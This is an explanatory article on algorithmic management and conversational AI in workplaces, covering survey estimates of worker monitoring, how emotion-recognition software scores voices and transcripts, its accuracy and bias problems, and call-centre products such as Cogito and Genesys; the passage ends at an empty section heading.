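# Conversational AI as a tool for managing and monitoring workers

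## What algorithmic management is and what a conversational agent adds to it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to fully or partly automate what managers do: assign, direct, monitor and evaluate work, and reward or discipline workers. Examples include a scheduling program that decides who works on Saturday, a ride-hailing app that picks a driver for each passenger, and a warehouse scanner that counts how many items a worker collects in an hour. Some of this software is simple and uses no artificial intelligence.

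Most of the systems that researchers first studied communicated with workers through maps, scores, icons and prewritten notifications. A conversational agent is software that exchanges speech or text with a person in ordinary language. Today it usually runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An employer can add one to a management system, for example as a chat window in a scheduling app or a voice in a headset. Some agents are also affective, meaning that they estimate the user's emotional state, adapt their replies to it, or express emotion themselves. The question is how assigning and scoring work change when workers can talk with the system and it responds to how they seem to feel.

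### Ride-hailing and warehouses

The term "algorithmic management" comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. Both companies are labour platforms, which match workers with tasks through an app and determine much of how the work is done. The term covers "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional devices around them, so it includes a company's rule about low ratings as well as the code.

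Lee and colleagues interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers and read the drivers' online forums. Three features of the app handled tasks that a manager would otherwise do. A matching program sent drivers trip requests, which they had 15 seconds to accept. A coloured map showed where fares had risen. A rating system evaluated drivers by passengers' star ratings and their own acceptance rates, and drivers who scored badly could lose access to the app. These features meant that a few human managers in each city could oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers.

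Warehouses brought similar methods to ordinary employees. Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, a review for the European Commission's research centre, describes Amazon warehouses that store goods in no order a person could learn. Workers there depend on a handheld scanner to show them where to walk, what to pick and how long they have, usually about a minute. The scanner also records their hourly rate, so managers can see who is slow. At one British site, the software measured and ranked workers, and human managers told the slowest tenth to speed up. Wood found a similar split between software and human managers in most places. Even the food-delivery platforms Deliveroo and Foodora kept human dispatchers who watched riders and sorted out problems. Telling workers how they are doing and what to change is the part of the job that a conversational agent could most obviously take over.

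### Six ways software controls work

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) combines the scattered studies into one framework. Its outline comes from Edwards, a theorist of workplace control, who in 1979 divided control into direction (specifying the work), evaluation (checking it) and discipline (punishing and rewarding workers). The paper describes two ways algorithms carry out each of these.

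| Heading | Function | What the software does | Example from Kellogg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Restricting | Shows only some information, or allows only some actions | Freelancers on Upwork who typed "Skype" or "email" to a client got an automatic warning against taking the work off the platform |
| Direction | Recommending | Suggests the choice the employer prefers | A program at a telecommunications company suggested which customers salespeople should target |
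| Evaluation | Recording | Logs behaviour in fine detail, often in real time | Fleet systems log a truck driver's speed, braking, idling and lane departures |
| Evaluation | Rating | Condenses data and opinions into a score | One company gave each contractor a single "kharma" score, and high scorers got better access to projects |
| Discipline | Replacing | Removes a worker and speeds up the search for another | Ride-hailing platforms deactivated drivers whose ratings fell too low |
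| Discipline | Rewarding | Gives out pay, better work or game points in response to behaviour | Office screens turned one sales team's deals into shots in a basketball game |

Recommendations often take the form of a nudge, which is a message, default or display meant to change behaviour without ordering it. Uber, for instance, used nudges to get drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe. Nudges can fail, as they did at the telecommunications company. The salespeople there could not see what the recommendations were based on, the suggestions often clashed with their own judgement of who would buy, and their pay depended on commission. They only pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them.

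Kellogg and colleagues also distinguish rational control, which appeals to a worker's self-interest, from normative control, which tries to win "hearts and minds". They present the six functions mainly as rational control and leave normative control to future research, although the basketball game is already hard to classify as one or the other. Wood made the related point in 2021 that directing people also involves emotional work that algorithms could not then do. Reassuring someone after a bad shift would be an example. Language models make the boundary between what algorithms can do and this kind of work much less clear than it looked in either review.

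### The loop, followed through one worker

In a running system, the six functions form a loop. The system captures a signal, infers a state from it, and issues a prompt or a score. A consequence follows, and the worker's response becomes new data.

Tomas, an invented call-centre worker, handles billing complaints. His headset sends the audio of each call to a program that logs the call's length and transcribes it. Continuous or repeated recording of this sort is called electronic performance monitoring. Biometric data are data produced by technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural features. They include the sound of Tomas's voice once a program has processed it, but not the written transcript.

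The program then works out from pitch, pace or wording that Tomas sounds flat. This step is emotion inference, an estimate of what a person feels from voice, face, body signals or words. The program may also give the call a sentiment score, a number for how positive or negative the conversation was. Tomas might be bored, but he might just as easily have a cold, and no step so far can distinguish the two.

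Next a heart-shaped icon appears on his screen, as in one of the call-centre coaching programs that Wood describes, prompting him to show more empathy. This is a live prompt, a hint or instruction that arrives during the task. Tomas was already doing what sociologists call emotional labour, which means producing or hiding feelings because the job requires it. Staying patient with a customer who is shouting about a bill is a large part of his job. The program now also measures that labour and sets a standard for how his patience should sound.

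The score's consequences depend on the employer. A supervisor might coach Tomas or ignore the number, and the employer might factor it into his bonus or shifts. It matters a good deal whether anyone listens to the call before acting on the score. A later review, *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory*, describes Wood's scale of human involvement. In "conditional" systems, which include most known examples, a human manager steps in when the system prompts them to. Under "high" automation the system can run without a manager, and under "full" automation no manager can intervene.

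Finally, Tomas adapts. Perhaps he discovers that saying "I completely understand" makes the heart go away, and starts saying it on every call. His record then shows an empathetic employee, regardless of how he feels or what customers think of him. Or he may slow down and listen, which makes his average call time worse. Wood's review includes a harsher case from Amazon warehouses, where the target rate is based on rates workers have already achieved, so working faster to reach the target today can raise it later.

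### What conversation could change

Two workers interviewed for Gallup's *Employees With Influence on Tech Adoption Are More Satisfied* described monitoring very differently. An insurance administrator's supervisor can see every email and, if a task is still open near its deadline, asks whether there is a problem or help would be useful. The administrator called this "a really good system of support". A telecoms technician, whose truck reports how hard the driver presses the pedals and whose company sends out the figures daily, said, "It's all numbers."

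Both jobs involve close monitoring, but in the first, somebody asks a question before drawing a conclusion. Two anecdotes can't show that the question made the difference, but they suggest what an employer might hope to get from software that can ask it. Such software could change every stage of the loop, though each of these changes is a hypothesis. Workers may not confide in software, believe it or do what it suggests just because it can hold a conversation.

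A conversational agent can ask workers questions as it collects data about them. It could ask Tomas why a call took 25 minutes and learn that the customer's husband had just died, which would correct a real error in his record. It could also collect information that call monitoring misses, such as trouble at home or what he thinks of his supervisor. Workers may be more candid with software than with a boss, or they may assume that the boss reads everything and say little.

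An agent that keeps months of conversations could draw a different inference, because it can compare today's flat voice with the way Tomas usually sounds. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that language models allow evaluation to include peer feedback, team climate and the quality of communication, which earlier language software handled poorly. Konjen offers this as a remedy for systems that reduce people to numbers. The argument is conceptual, with no data behind it, and the same capability could add to the problem by letting employers score how someone talks to colleagues.

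A conversational agent can add explanation and persuasion to the prompts that workers receive. In the study by Lee and colleagues, one driver turned down a passenger more than ten minutes away because three other drivers appeared to be waiting right beside the pick-up point, so the request looked like a mistake. Another had driven as far as 17 miles to collect someone after working out that hardly any other drivers were on the road. The app explained neither assignment. This early research is a fairly strong hint that workers cooperate more when an instruction makes sense to them, so an agent that gives reasons should get more cooperation than a bare notification.

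But a reason only has to sound right to have this effect. A language model can give a plausible explanation of why Tomas got the late shift without access to the calculation that assigned it. Whether true explanations persuade better than invented ones is a separate question, and probably the more important one for workers.

Kellogg and colleagues observe that replacing a manager with an algorithm can make it harder for workers to question a decision. An agent would at least let Tomas complain at any hour. That helps him if the agent can correct the score or pass the case to someone who can. If it can only express sympathy, he will get a more polite version of the generic automated replies that critics accused Uber of sending its drivers.

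The last change is that an agent can be present for every minute of every shift, whereas a supervisor has other staff to look after and goes home. The drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed relied on online forums to learn from one another how the app worked. A worker who can ask the employer's agent the same questions may turn to colleagues less often, and each question leaves a record that the employer could read.

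### How many workers this already touches

Estimates of how common algorithmic management is vary widely, mostly because surveys differ in whom they question and what they cover. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) employer survey, first reported in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. It counted a firm as a user if the firm had at least one of 15 kinds of tool. By that measure, 90% of firms in the United States were users, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

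The 15 tools on the list range from software that allocates shifts to software that monitors the "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails". A follow-up brief, the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, attributes the high totals to this breadth. In the European countries, 69% of managers reported tools that instruct workers and 67% reported tools that monitor them, but only 35% reported tools that evaluate them. European firms were also less likely to have tools that draw on phone conversations or emails than tools that log working time or speed. American firms used every type heavily, and more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools.

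American workers give a much lower figure. *The American Job Quality Study* (2025), a survey by the non-profit Jobs for the Future, Gallup and other partners, asked how much an employer or client uses technology to monitor the respondent's work performance. According to Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance*, the survey reached 18,429 adults in January and February 2025, all of whom had worked for pay in the previous week. Among employees, 42% reported at least a little monitoring (12% "a lot", 14% "some" and 16% "a little"), 40% reported none, and 17% were not sure.

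In the US, 90% of managers report algorithmic management tools at their firms, while 42% of employees report being monitored. Both figures can be right because the OECD counted firms that own a tool, and a firm may use it on only part of its staff. For example, if all firms were the same size and 90% of them each monitored half their workers, an employer survey would show 90% and a worker survey 45%.

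Wording also contributes to the gap. The OECD counts software that records working time as monitoring, but many people who clock in on a screen would not describe that as technology monitoring their performance. When Hertel-Fernandez asked 1,273 American workers in 2024 about specific kinds of monitoring, such as cameras and device tracking, 69% reported at least one. Only 37% said their productivity was monitored, which is close to the 42%. The scheduling tools on the OECD's list do not explain the gap, since the American figure for monitoring tools alone is also 90%.

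Survey figures also depend on what workers know, and they may never notice software that runs in the background. If all the unsure employees in the 2025 survey were in fact monitored, the total would be 59%. Hertel-Fernandez also found that union members reported regular automated monitoring more often than other workers, but could not tell whether these members experienced more of it or had simply heard more about it. The choice of sample can also raise a figure. The Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) and several Nordic think tanks surveyed more than 6,000 union members, and FEPS's *Computer in command* (2024) puts exposure at 76% in sectors such as warehousing and telemarketing, where one would expect it to be high.

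The worker surveys are the better guide to how many people notice that software is monitoring their work. In the United States, they point to somewhere between two-fifths and two-thirds of workers, depending on the wording of the question. Neither these surveys nor the OECD survey measured conversational agents. The OECD's list has no entry for software that talks with workers, and its item on the tone of calls also covers their content, so it does not measure emotion inference separately.

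## How software infers emotion from a worker's voice and words

Software that labels a worker as sounding flat uses the sound of the worker's voice, the words spoken, or both. The two methods start with different data and fail at different points. Some laws also treat them differently, because only the processed voice counts as biometric data.

### From voice to score

The program first cuts the recording into frames, which are slices of a few hundredths of a second. The sound barely changes within a slice that short, so the program can measure the slice's pitch and energy (roughly, its loudness). Over longer stretches it measures how fast Tomas talks, how long he pauses, and how often he and the customer talk over each other. Cogito, a company that sells coaching software to call centres, advertises that it analyses more than 200 voice signals.

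A fast, loud voice could come from anger, excitement or a bad phone line, so these measurements don't identify an emotion by themselves. To infer emotion from them, developers train a model on clips that people have labelled by emotion, adjusting it until its outputs come close to the labels. The model can then label new clips.

Many newer systems replace the hand-picked measurements with a speech encoder, a neural network already trained on large amounts of recorded speech to turn sound into lists of numbers. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) average an encoder's output over a whole clip and pass the result to two small output layers, one that scores activation (from calm to excited) and one that scores valence (from negative to positive). Other systems give a probability for each of several categories, such as 60% neutral, 30% sad and 10%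 angry, though a supervisor's screen might show only the word "neutral".

Speech language models, a more recent option, accept audio and answer questions about it in text. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them on 35 datasets, with five versions of the prompt. It scored the results with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses an emotion or reports one that isn't there. For one of the models, the best and worst prompts were more than 20 points apart on 11 of the datasets. An employer could therefore change workers' emotion scores just by rewording the prompt.

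### From words to label

Speech recognition first turns a phone call into a transcript, a step that text chats don't need. The employer's software sends the text to a language model with an instruction such as "Rate the agent's tone as warm, neutral or impatient", and the model returns a label, sometimes with a reason. Older systems use smaller models trained on labelled text, or count words from a list of emotional terms.

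The instruction can cover attitude or stress as easily as tone, and the model will usually give an answer even when the transcript contains too little evidence for one. A transcript of Tomas saying "That's great" doesn't show whether he sighed first. The model also treats transcription errors as evidence. If the speech recogniser writes "I can't help you with that" where Tomas said "I can", the language model may read the transcript correctly and still wrongly label him unhelpful.

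Words and sound complement each other. El-Tawil and colleagues note that activation comes through mainly in sound and valence mainly in language. In *MEDUSA*, Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2025) built a system that uses both sound and words. It transcribes each clip, runs the audio and the transcript through separate encoders, and merges the results at several stages. They trained 14 variants, most of them combining sound and text, and then a small final model that learned how much weight to give each variant.

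### What the labels record

All of these systems depend on labelled examples, either to train the model or to test it. The largest collection in *VoxEmo* is MSP-Podcast, about 213,000 clips of English speech from podcasts. According to *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025), raters on a crowdsourcing site listened to each clip and chose its main emotion from nine options, including "neutral" and "other". At least five people rated every clip.

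Raters often disagree about which emotion a clip expresses. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one rater chooses neutral, two choose angry and two choose sad. Researchers can keep the whole split as the label (20% neutral, 40% angry, 40% sad), but many keep only the most common choice, and here two are tied. MSP-Podcast marks clips like this "No Agreement". According to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025), they do not appear in the test set.

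Recordings by actors are usually labeled instead with the emotion the actor set out to portray. So "angry" in a dataset means either that listeners thought a clip sounded angry or that somebody was acting angry, and it doesn't record what the speaker felt.

### Scores on unacted speech

The best public test of voice systems on natural speech is a 2025 competition that used MSP-Podcast. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, the organisers' summary, reports that 93 research teams took part. Teams had to sort clips into eight categories: anger, happiness, sadness, fear, surprise, contempt, disgust and neutral. The winning system, by Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, was right 43% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. The organisers' baseline had an F1 score of 33, and *ABHINAYA* (2025) reports 42 for the system that came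 fourth and 44 for a version its developers finished after the deadline.

These scores are far better than chance but still poor for judging an individual call. It's hard to say how accurate the software would be in a call centre. A detector that only had to tell anger from everything else could do much better, because that is easier than choosing among eight emotions. But the test left out the clips that people couldn't agree on, and a working system has to score every call.

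Test scores are much higher on acted speech. After Zhang and colleagues trained one of their two models further on each dataset, its average F1 was 66 on acted recordings and 40 on natural ones. It scored 99.9 on an English set in which four speakers read from scripts, and 41 on a set of Taiwanese Mandarin podcasts. A vendor could truthfully quote either number as the accuracy of the same model, so a buyer should ask what kind of speech was in the test.

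More data may not close this gap, since the model stayed below 40 even on MSP-Podcast, the largest dataset. Both models in the study are small, with about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Older results in the field also deserve some suspicion. *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches* cites a finding that 81% of papers using one popular acted dataset had results that others couldn't reproduce, mainly because there was no standard way to divide it into training and test clips.

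### Whether the label matches the feeling

Even a perfect score on these tests would only mean that the software agrees with listeners. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues made the classic scientific objection in a 2019 review about faces. They argued that people express the same emotion differently depending on the person, the situation and the culture, and that one expression can go with several emotions, so a scowl is weak evidence of anger. The same reasoning applies to voices, where researchers can now measure the problem.

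El-Tawil and colleagues trained models on listeners' ratings of podcast speech, then tested them on 273 unacted monologues whose speakers had rated their own state immediately afterwards. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. For activation, the voice model scored 0.48 against listeners' ratings of the monologues and 0.03 against the speakers' own. The listeners' activation ratings didn't agree with the speakers' at all. For valence, most of the models scored around 0.3 against the speakers' ratings.

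"Flat" is mostly a judgement about activation, the dimension that failed. If the result carries over to call centres, the heart icon on Tomas's screen indicates how he would come across to a listener, but almost nothing about how energetic or tired he feels.

The study found an exception when the content mattered a great deal to the speaker. A language model's agreement on valence then rose to 0.8, compared with near zero for unimportant content. The result needs confirming, because the same model, gpt-oss-20B, had also rated how much the content mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of those ratings. It is plausible, though, since people probably show more of what they feel when talking about a divorce than when reading out a refund policy. Most of what Tomas says at work is closer to reading out a refund policy.

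Text has a similar gap. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 social media users, who marked which of 28 emotion labels applied to their own posts. Five language models from 2024 then labelled the same posts and reached an F1 of 40 against the users' own labels. Human readers who shared the user's age group, gender and race reached 32, and those who differed on at least two of these reached 28. The models did better than the human readers, but when they reported an emotion they were still wrong more often than right. Newer models may well score higher, but no model can detect a feeling that left no trace in the text.

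Emotion is probably harder to infer at work than online. People who post online often want others to know how they feel, whereas a call-centre worker who is good at emotional labour will be especially hard to read.

Developers have a reasonable reply, which is that a company doesn't need to know anyone's feelings to predict a complaint or a lost customer. A cancelled account is a recorded event, so the company can check its predictions against what happened. MIT News' *Watch your tone*, a 2016 profile of Cogito, describes research by its co-founder Alex Pentland along these lines. Pentland and colleagues predicted the outcomes of job interviews, investment pitches and dates with 70 to 80% accuracy from how people spoke, without knowing what they said. (It would help to know how often those pitches failed. If three-quarters of them did, someone who always predicted failure would be 75% accurate.)

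The reply works for predictions about customers. If long pauses come before cancellations, a company can use the pauses to predict cancellations without any theory of emotion. But the reply doesn't justify telling Tomas that he lacks empathy, because nobody has tested that claim. Even a good prediction of complaints can be an unfair way to score workers, since some of them get angrier customers than others. The profile also moves quickly from pauses and interruptions to claims about emotion, such as whether callers sound "annoyed, disinterested, or confused".

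### A month in a South Korean call centre

A different approach is to ask workers how they feel and then look for data that predicts their answers. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) did this at a city government's call centre in South Korea for *Understanding Behind the Smile of Emotion Workers*, a paper presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Eighteen of the centre's 24 agents took part for a month in summer 2023, and 17 of the 18 were women.

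Each agent wore a Fitbit that recorded heart rate and steps. A sensor on the desk measured carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and a tablet beside the keyboard picked up the vibrations of typing and other movement. Call logs from the centre's server recorded the length of each call, whether it was a complaint, and the agent's typed notes. After every call, agents rated how stressful it had been from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped three agents whose ratings looked unreliable, which left 7,442 calls. They counted a call as high-stress if its rating was above that agent's average, and about a third were.

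Removing the call logs hurt the stress predictions more than removing any other source. Within the logs, complaints, longer calls and longer notes all helped to predict stress. This fits the reasons agents gave in interviews. They described callers who couldn't explain their problem or who needed the same answer several times, both of which make a call longer.

The best model was not very accurate, however. Given one high-stress and one low-stress call at random, it would rank them correctly about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best combination of data, which included call logs, scored only about 4 percentage points higher on this measure than the one without them. The study used one basic wristband, which doesn't record heart-rate variability (a standard marker of stress) during the day. It therefore doesn't support the claim by one of the researchers, quoted in NYU Tandon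 School of Engineering's *Your Call Center Rep Is Emotionally Exhausted*, that the call log reveals more about how someone feels "than a wearable ever could". The study also can't show whether logs beat voice or text, because the researchers didn't analyse any call audio or transcripts.

Agents described different reactions to stressful calls. Seven said they moved less, while five described active responses such as sighing or drinking water. Stillness at a desk could therefore mean stress in one person and calm in another. Models trained on an agent's own history eventually beat the general model on average, but this took about 330 calls per person, and even then they didn't beat it for five of the 15 agents. Heart-rate data has a further problem, because physical and felt stress don't always change together. In a second workplace study, *When Feeling and Physiology Diverge* (Kim, Jung and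 colleagues, 2026), participants noticed that the two could change differently before and after short stress-relief exercises.

One agent in the first study remembered a customer who vented for about 11 minutes and then said they felt better. "I pretended to be happy," the agent said, but it hurt. A voice model trained on listeners' ratings might well have scored that call as pleasant, although the log did record how long it lasted.

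Lee, Lim and colleagues argue that individual predictions should go to the agent, not to managers, and that employers shouldn't use them to evaluate anyone, but nothing technical enforces these limits. Call centres already keep these logs, so an employer could try to estimate stress from them without installing new sensors.

### Who gets misread

Software that infers emotion makes more errors for some workers than for others. When it analyses words, some of this difference comes from mistakes in the transcript. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) cites a study in which commercial speech recognisers made nearly twice as many errors for speakers of African American Vernacular English as for white speakers. Dysarthria, a group of conditions that weaken control of the muscles used in speech, has a larger effect. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large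 Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that recognisers often get more than 30% of words wrong when the impairment is moderate and more than 60% when it is severe. Analysing the voice instead helps little, because dysarthric speech may lack the intonation and pitch cues that signal emotion, according to *Empowering Dysarthric Speech* (2024).

Software can misread emotion in a dialect even when the transcript is accurate. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion models on 875 tweets from Los Angeles. For tweets with many features of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), the correct labels came only from African American annotators who speak it. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly reported anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in General American English and 60% of those in AAVE. GPT-4o mini made far fewer such errors overall, but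 it made them 2.8 times as often on AAVE tweets as on General American ones. It also missed joy four times as often in the AAVE tweets.

The exact percentages matter less than the ratios. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or higher, a very low threshold that was bound to produce false alarms. The tweets also date from 2010 to 2014, and only three annotators spoke the dialect. But the threshold was the same for both groups of tweets, and all four of the stronger models erred in the same direction. The models' labels also tracked profanity more closely than those annotators' labels did, which suggests that the models treated some friendly swearing as hostile.

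Whether the software is less accurate for women or men can depend on the stage. Some studies find more transcription errors for women, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, while *CO-VADA* (2025) cites work in which emotion recognition from voice was more accurate for women. Language also matters. Asking for a transcript first helped one of the models in *VoxEmo* on six of seven natural datasets. The exception was Urdu, which speech models cover poorly, but the Urdu set has only 400 clips, so this is weak evidence. Accent is the biggest gap in the research, since the accent figures above come from speech recognition, not from models that infer emotion from voice.

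### What false alarms do to one worker's record

Such errors can end up in a worker's personnel file. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Tomas takes 1,000 calls and is hostile in 50 of them. A detector catches 80% of the hostile calls, which is 40, and wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, which is 95. Only 40 of its 135 flags, or about 30%, are correct.

This detector is better than the tests above would suggest, but most of its flags are still wrong. Calm calls outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, so a small error rate on the calm calls produces more flags than a high success rate on the hostile ones. If Tomas were hostile in only 10 calls, which seems more realistic for someone who has kept the job, the detector would flag 107 calls and be right about only 8.

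Tomas's hypothetical colleague Ines behaves exactly as he does, but the false-alarm rate for her accent is 15%. The relative gap between their rates is smaller than those Dorn and colleagues measured for dialect in text. In this example, their employer scores each worker by the share of calls that are not flagged.

| Per 1,000 calls (illustrative) | Tomas, 10% false alarms | Ines, 15% false alarms |
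|---|---|---|
| Hostile calls | 50 | 50 |
| Hostile calls flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Other calls wrongly flagged | 95 | about 143 |
| Total flags | 135 | about 183 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 22% |
| Score | 86.5 | about 81.8 |

If the bonus requires a score of 85, Tomas gets it and Ines does not. To collect as many flags as Ines, Tomas would have to be hostile in about 118 calls instead of 50. Her accent therefore affects her score as much as more than doubling her hostile calls would. Taking more calls won't help her, because the gap comes from the detector rather than bad luck in a small sample.

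The employer could make the detector stricter so that it flags fewer calm calls, but it would then miss more hostile ones. Staff may also stop paying attention to the detector. In *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025), 13 call-centre workers largely ignored their assistant's emotion labels, although the study couldn't establish exactly why.

Having a supervisor listen to every flagged call would remove most of the false flags, but the supervisor would have to listen to 183 of Ines's calls. The two workers would still not be equal, because the supervisor would hear about a third more of her calls than of Tomas's and have that many more chances to notice something else to criticise.

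## Live prompts and automatic scores in call centres

How much harm a wrong emotion label does depends on how the software uses it. The label may appear on the worker's screen for only a few seconds, or it may count towards a score that the employer keeps for months. Cogito's coaching software, one of the best-known products of this kind, can use labels in both ways.

### One call from start to finish

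Suppose Tomas's employer uses Cogito, software that analyses both voices while he talks with a customer about a bill. Cogito's *Real-Time Coaching and Guidance for Your Agents*, an undated product page, says the software turns the sound into advice within a few hundred milliseconds. Tomas sees the advice as a short cue, either in a small app or as an alert that slides onto his screen. His employer decides how often cues appear and can vary this by type of call or how long an agent has worked there.

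Some cues concern only the mechanics of speech. *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center* (Christl, 2023), a case study for the Austrian research group Cracked Labs, describes a Cogito screen that lists slow responses, interruptions, long silences and talking too fast. Other cues concern emotion, such as telling the agent to show empathy when the software detects a negative feeling in the customer. A manager whose call centre used CallMiner, a rival product, estimated in 2018 that a worker saw three to five notifications a minute.

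Meanwhile, Tomas's supervisor has a dashboard with two running scores, one for the customer's experience and one for the employee's. Cogito presents the employee's score as a check on well-being. The software alerts the supervisor to calls that need attention, and the supervisor can listen in with one click. Afterwards, the software combines the cues from all of Tomas's calls into a personal coaching plan, and his app shows his progress towards the plan's goals.

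Employers can use Cogito's data for more than the coaching the company describes. They can connect Cogito to larger call-centre systems such as Genesys, which can convert metrics from other software into points and rankings. A manager could also put a low score in a worker's disciplinary file.

Several insurance call-centre agents who worked with Cogito spoke to the journalist Josh Dzieza in 2020, and Christl recounts what they said. The empathy alarm went off while one agent was laughing with joy over the birth of a child, and a supervisor then reviewed the call. Another said that agents could meet their empathy targets by saying "sorry" a lot, whether or not it was appropriate. These agents spent ten hours a day on calls that often involved terminal illness or miscarriage, and were supposed to finish each one within 12 minutes. We can't tell from a few interviews how common such failures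 are, but these accounts suggest that the employer was using empathy prompts when it needed to allow longer calls and hire more staff.

### Humana, MetLife and the current owner

The health insurer Humana was an early showcase for the product. According to Advisory Board (2019), a healthcare research firm, Humana's pharmacy call centre had 1,700 agents, and the software monitored most of their calls. A typical agent took 30 to 40 calls a day. Joshua Feast, Cogito's founder and chief executive, argued that the software helps with "compassion fatigue", in which agents may know how to show empathy but show less of it as the day goes on without noticing.

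This is a better argument than the claim that software can detect feelings, because it only requires the software to rate how Tomas sounds to a listener.

The insurer MetLife introduced Cogito at ten US call centres over about a year, according to a report quoted by Best Practice AI, a website that collects business case studies. One employee said it had helped her cut her average call time nearly in half, and another said it had helped her speak more slowly. According to the report, agents took an average of 700 calls a week, but that is as many as a Humana agent would take in a month, so the number may be a mistake.

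Verint, a larger seller of call-centre software, bought Cogito in October 2024. Call Centre Helper's *Verint Has Acquired Cognito to Advance AI-Driven CX* gives the price as $38.2 million, plus up to $23.2 million more if the business met certain targets. By December, Verint had used Cogito's technology to build a "CX/EX Scoring Bot" (customer and employee experience). *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that the bot tracks every call in a call centre and scores it live.

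The investment firm Thoma Bravo has since bought Verint itself. It completed the purchase on 26 November 2025 and combined Verint with Calabrio, which it already owned, according to SalesTechStar's *Thoma Bravo Completes Acquisition of Verint*. Verint now presents Cogito as part of its range, alongside the Scoring Bot and a Coaching Bot that prompts agents during calls. Union Square Advisors, the bank that advised Cogito on its sale to Verint, says that Verint has more than 10,000 customers, including 85% of the Fortune 100. That figure covers everything Verint sells, so it doesn't show how many workers receive emotion cues.

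### From a few calls to every call

Supervisors used to judge agents by listening to a small sample of their calls. The trade-press article *The Algorithm Never Blinks* (Scott, 2025) puts that sample at 1 to 3%. A vendor case study, *a top 5 health insurance company improves customer experience with Cogito*, reports that supervisors at one regional health plan went from having information on 3% of calls to having it on all of them.

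When a supervisor hears only a few calls, an agent's rating depends heavily on luck. At Humana's pace, Tomas would take about 700 calls a month, and his supervisor would hear between 7 and 21 of them. Suppose that 5% of his calls go badly. A random sample of 7 would contain no bad calls about 70% of the time, and even a sample of 21 would contain none about a third of the time. If the supervisor happened to hear two bad calls out of seven, Tomas would look far worse than he is. Scoring every call removes this luck and can also find rare problems, such as an agent occasionally skipping a legally required statement.

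However, the supervisor heard each sampled call in full and could tell laughter from distress. The software scores every call but interprets them less accurately, and scoring more calls doesn't cancel out a consistent error such as misreading Ines's accent.

When employers checked only a sample of calls, reviewers never heard most of an agent's lapses. An employer that scores every call has to decide how many lapses are normal for a tired person, which it could previously avoid.

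### What managers can configure

Christl's study of Genesys is the most detailed public account of these systems. Genesys says its cloud product manages 720,000 workers for 4,000 customers. Christl read several thousand pages of the company's documentation, so the study shows what the software lets employers do, but Christl says that how they actually use it remains unclear.

Genesys can calculate a sentiment score from a list of phrases. Each phrase has a point value, positive for "thank you" or "perfect" and negative for "ridiculous" or "unfair". The software finds the phrases in the transcript and adds up the points for each speaker. In one example from the documentation, the customer scored −30 and the agent +27, so the whole conversation scored −3.

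An agent may do an excellent job of calming an upset caller, but the conversation can still count as negative. Another agent could get a positive total just by answering a cheerful caller. Ranking agents only by the points for their own words would be fairer, but it would reward them for using the phrases on the scoring list.

Managers can set up many other features in a similar way.

| Feature in Genesys | What a manager can set | What can follow |
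|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | Phrases that agents should use or avoid, such as "calm down" | An alert to the supervisor |
| After-call timer | The seconds allowed for finishing notes | A display that turns yellow, then red, and an alert if time runs out |
| Performance alerts | Limits for hold time, customer ratings and other measures | A real-time message to the supervisor |
| Evaluation form | Questions for a reviewer who listens to a call | A numeric score, a coaching appointment or training |
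| Points | Targets for call length, punctuality or phrases used | A ranking within the team |
| Skill profile | Ratings for qualities such as "friendliness" and "tone of voice" | A change in which calls the system sends to the agent |

The practice in the last row can create a feedback loop if a low friendliness rating changes which calls an agent gets, because those calls can affect the next rating. For example, an agent who gets more angry customers may find it hard to raise the rating again.

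Genesys does not appear to calculate bonuses, but its competitor NICE sells a module that does. In NICE's example, the software combines call length, punctuality, customer satisfaction and a quality score into one number, which determines a $1,000 payment. The marketing material doesn't make clear whether this is a bonus or the agent's whole wage. A dashboard shows agents how much they would earn if they miss, meet or exceed their targets.

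Some settings, such as the after-call timer, can protect workers or put pressure on them, depending on how the employer uses them. An employer can use the timer to hurry agents into the next call, or to stop them from ending the after-call period early, which Genesys suggests as a way to give them time to "cool down". The difference matters a lot to an agent who has just been shouted at.

### Summaries, grades and suggested wording

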